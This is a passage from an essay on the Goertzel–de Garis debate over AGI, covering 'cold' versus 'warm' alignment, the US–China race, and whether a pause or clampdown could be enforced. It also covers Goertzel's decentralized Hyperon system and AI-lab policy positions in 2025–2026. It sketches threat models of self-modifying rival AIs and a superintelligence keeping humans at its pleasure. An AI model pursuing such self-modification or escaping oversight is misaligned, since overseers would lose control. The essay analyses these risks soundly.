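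Goertzel said that raising kind children isn't that hard and that three of his have grown up to be nice people. Shapira replied that it is difficult to know how much of their kindness was built in. This is the weak point in comparing AGI to children. Goertzel accepts that a child is born with the capacity for compassion and that AGI designers would have to build it. He thinks building it is no harder than other major engineering projects and that the real difficulty is getting funding, though he hasn't yet tested his own design at human level.

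In his 2026 essay *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel also sets a lower target than friendliness. He distinguishes "warm" alignment, in which the machine shares human goals, from "cold" alignment, in which it never does anything horrible to people, whatever it wants. He thinks people need only the cold kind to survive. A superintelligence that kept humans the way people keep butterflies might meet this standard for as long as it liked keeping them.

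In the same essay, Goertzel admits to mixed feelings about humanity's future. As a Cosmist he accepts that species rise and fall, but as a husband, father and grandfather he would "really, really like" the human species to continue. De Garis remains torn too, so neither man fits entirely in either camp, although de Garis predicts the war and Goertzel doubts it.

### Ideals or rivalry?

Another question in the debate was whether people are building AGI for Cosmist reasons or because the United States and China fear each other. The industry's audience includes real Cosmists. Goertzel mentions his friend Dan Faggella, who tells people inside the leading laboratories that AGI should aim to be a "worthy successor" to humanity. But most of the public argument is about winning. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on how competition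 over AGI, especially between the United States and China, could affect international stability. In May 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate that the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely, a view that doesn't depend on Cosmism. *‘It’s missing something’* (2025), a *Guardian* article, reports his testimony and the vast sums that both countries are spending.

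De Garis's 2008 account already included rival defence ministries, so he can fairly say that he predicted this rivalry. It worries Goertzel too. He told Shapira that he expects human-level AGI around 2029 and a significantly superhuman machine six to twelve months later. He fears that in between, an American AI and a Chinese AI might have to compete to modify themselves fastest, leaving no time for caution.

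This is very close to de Garis's first-strike window, with a rival government in place of the Cosmists. Goertzel doesn't predict a war at this point, but on his timetable the window would last about a year at most.

Goertzel is also in the race. Shapira asked whether he would turn a dial that halved the time every group needed for its next AI breakthrough. Goertzel said yes, because he thinks his own group can get there first. Any other laboratory head could give the same answer for the same reason, which is how an arms race works even when everyone in it means well.

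### If something went badly wrong

A serious accident could quickly turn a large part of the public into Terrans. The two debated whether such an accident would also lead to a global clampdown. If a clampdown worked, de Garis's war might never happen, because the Terrans would have won by law. If some countries ignored it, others might consider using force.

Goertzel argues that nobody could enforce a pause in advanced AI development for long. He is criticising Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, which wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing that development. A pause requires each side to check that the others have stopped. He says such checks are conceivable only if AGI needs enormous computing centres that inspectors can find, and he is designing his own system, Hyperon, to run on ordinary computers scattered around the world.

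For now, Goertzel's premise is mostly a hope. The leading companies train their models in enormous data centres, so inspectors enforcing a clampdown in the next few years would have something to inspect. If Hyperon succeeds, they no longer will, and Goertzel will have helped to make a peaceful ban impossible. He would answer that the technology will spread anyway and that an open network watched by many people is safer than a secret laboratory.

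He admits that this is weakest against biological weapons. A group of terrorists might need only an AI a tenth as capable as the main network to design one, and surveillance can't recall a virus once it is released. He replies that secrecy wouldn't reliably prevent such an attack either, since spies steal secrets. That is fair, but keeping the secret for even five years would still give others that time to develop a vaccine.

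Goertzel told Shapira that a benevolent, democratic world government might be a pleasant idea but that geopolitics isn't heading that way. If he is right, there will be no world government to run a clampdown or for de Garis's Terrans to seize.

### Cosmists and Terrans in the politics of 2025 and 2026

De Garis put his war in the second half of the century, so nothing that happened by 2026 could refute it. His forecasts of the debate before the war are easier to check. According to the profile of him that Danaylov published, de Garis was advising on a Hollywood film about species dominance in 2012 and believed the issue would be mainstream by 2014. He was about a decade early, but governments and companies now argue seriously about self-improving machines, which very few politicians were discussing when he first raised the subject in 1989.

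Some people who build AI also want limits on it, so they don't fit either of de Garis's two camps. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help them pace AI progress. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI, put the number of signatories at about 1,337. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the government should be able to block risky training, but he opposed a general pause. A Terran would object that these people were still risking everyone's life, and an impatient Cosmist would object to the delay.

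As Goertzel describes it, OpenAI wants the United States to stay ahead and defensive uses of AI to grow faster than offensive ones, with a government body that tests advanced models but can't block them. This position fits neither camp. Goertzel rejects both companies' plans. He wants faster development, but in a network that no company or country owns. The four parties disagree about speed, ownership and national power, but none wants to keep artilects from ever existing.

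This looks much more like the quarrel Goertzel expected in 2001, when he thought the dispute over AI would get mixed up with money and national pride. It supports his view only partly, because most of these people work for AI companies and the strongest Terrans probably don't. A movement against artilects could grow outside the industry while the industry's leaders argued about how fast to develop AI.

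A few attacks on AI companies wouldn't show which man was right, since de Garis predicts sabotage and Goertzel concedes that some violence is possible. If American and Chinese opponents of AI began to organise together against both their governments, that would be better evidence for de Garis.
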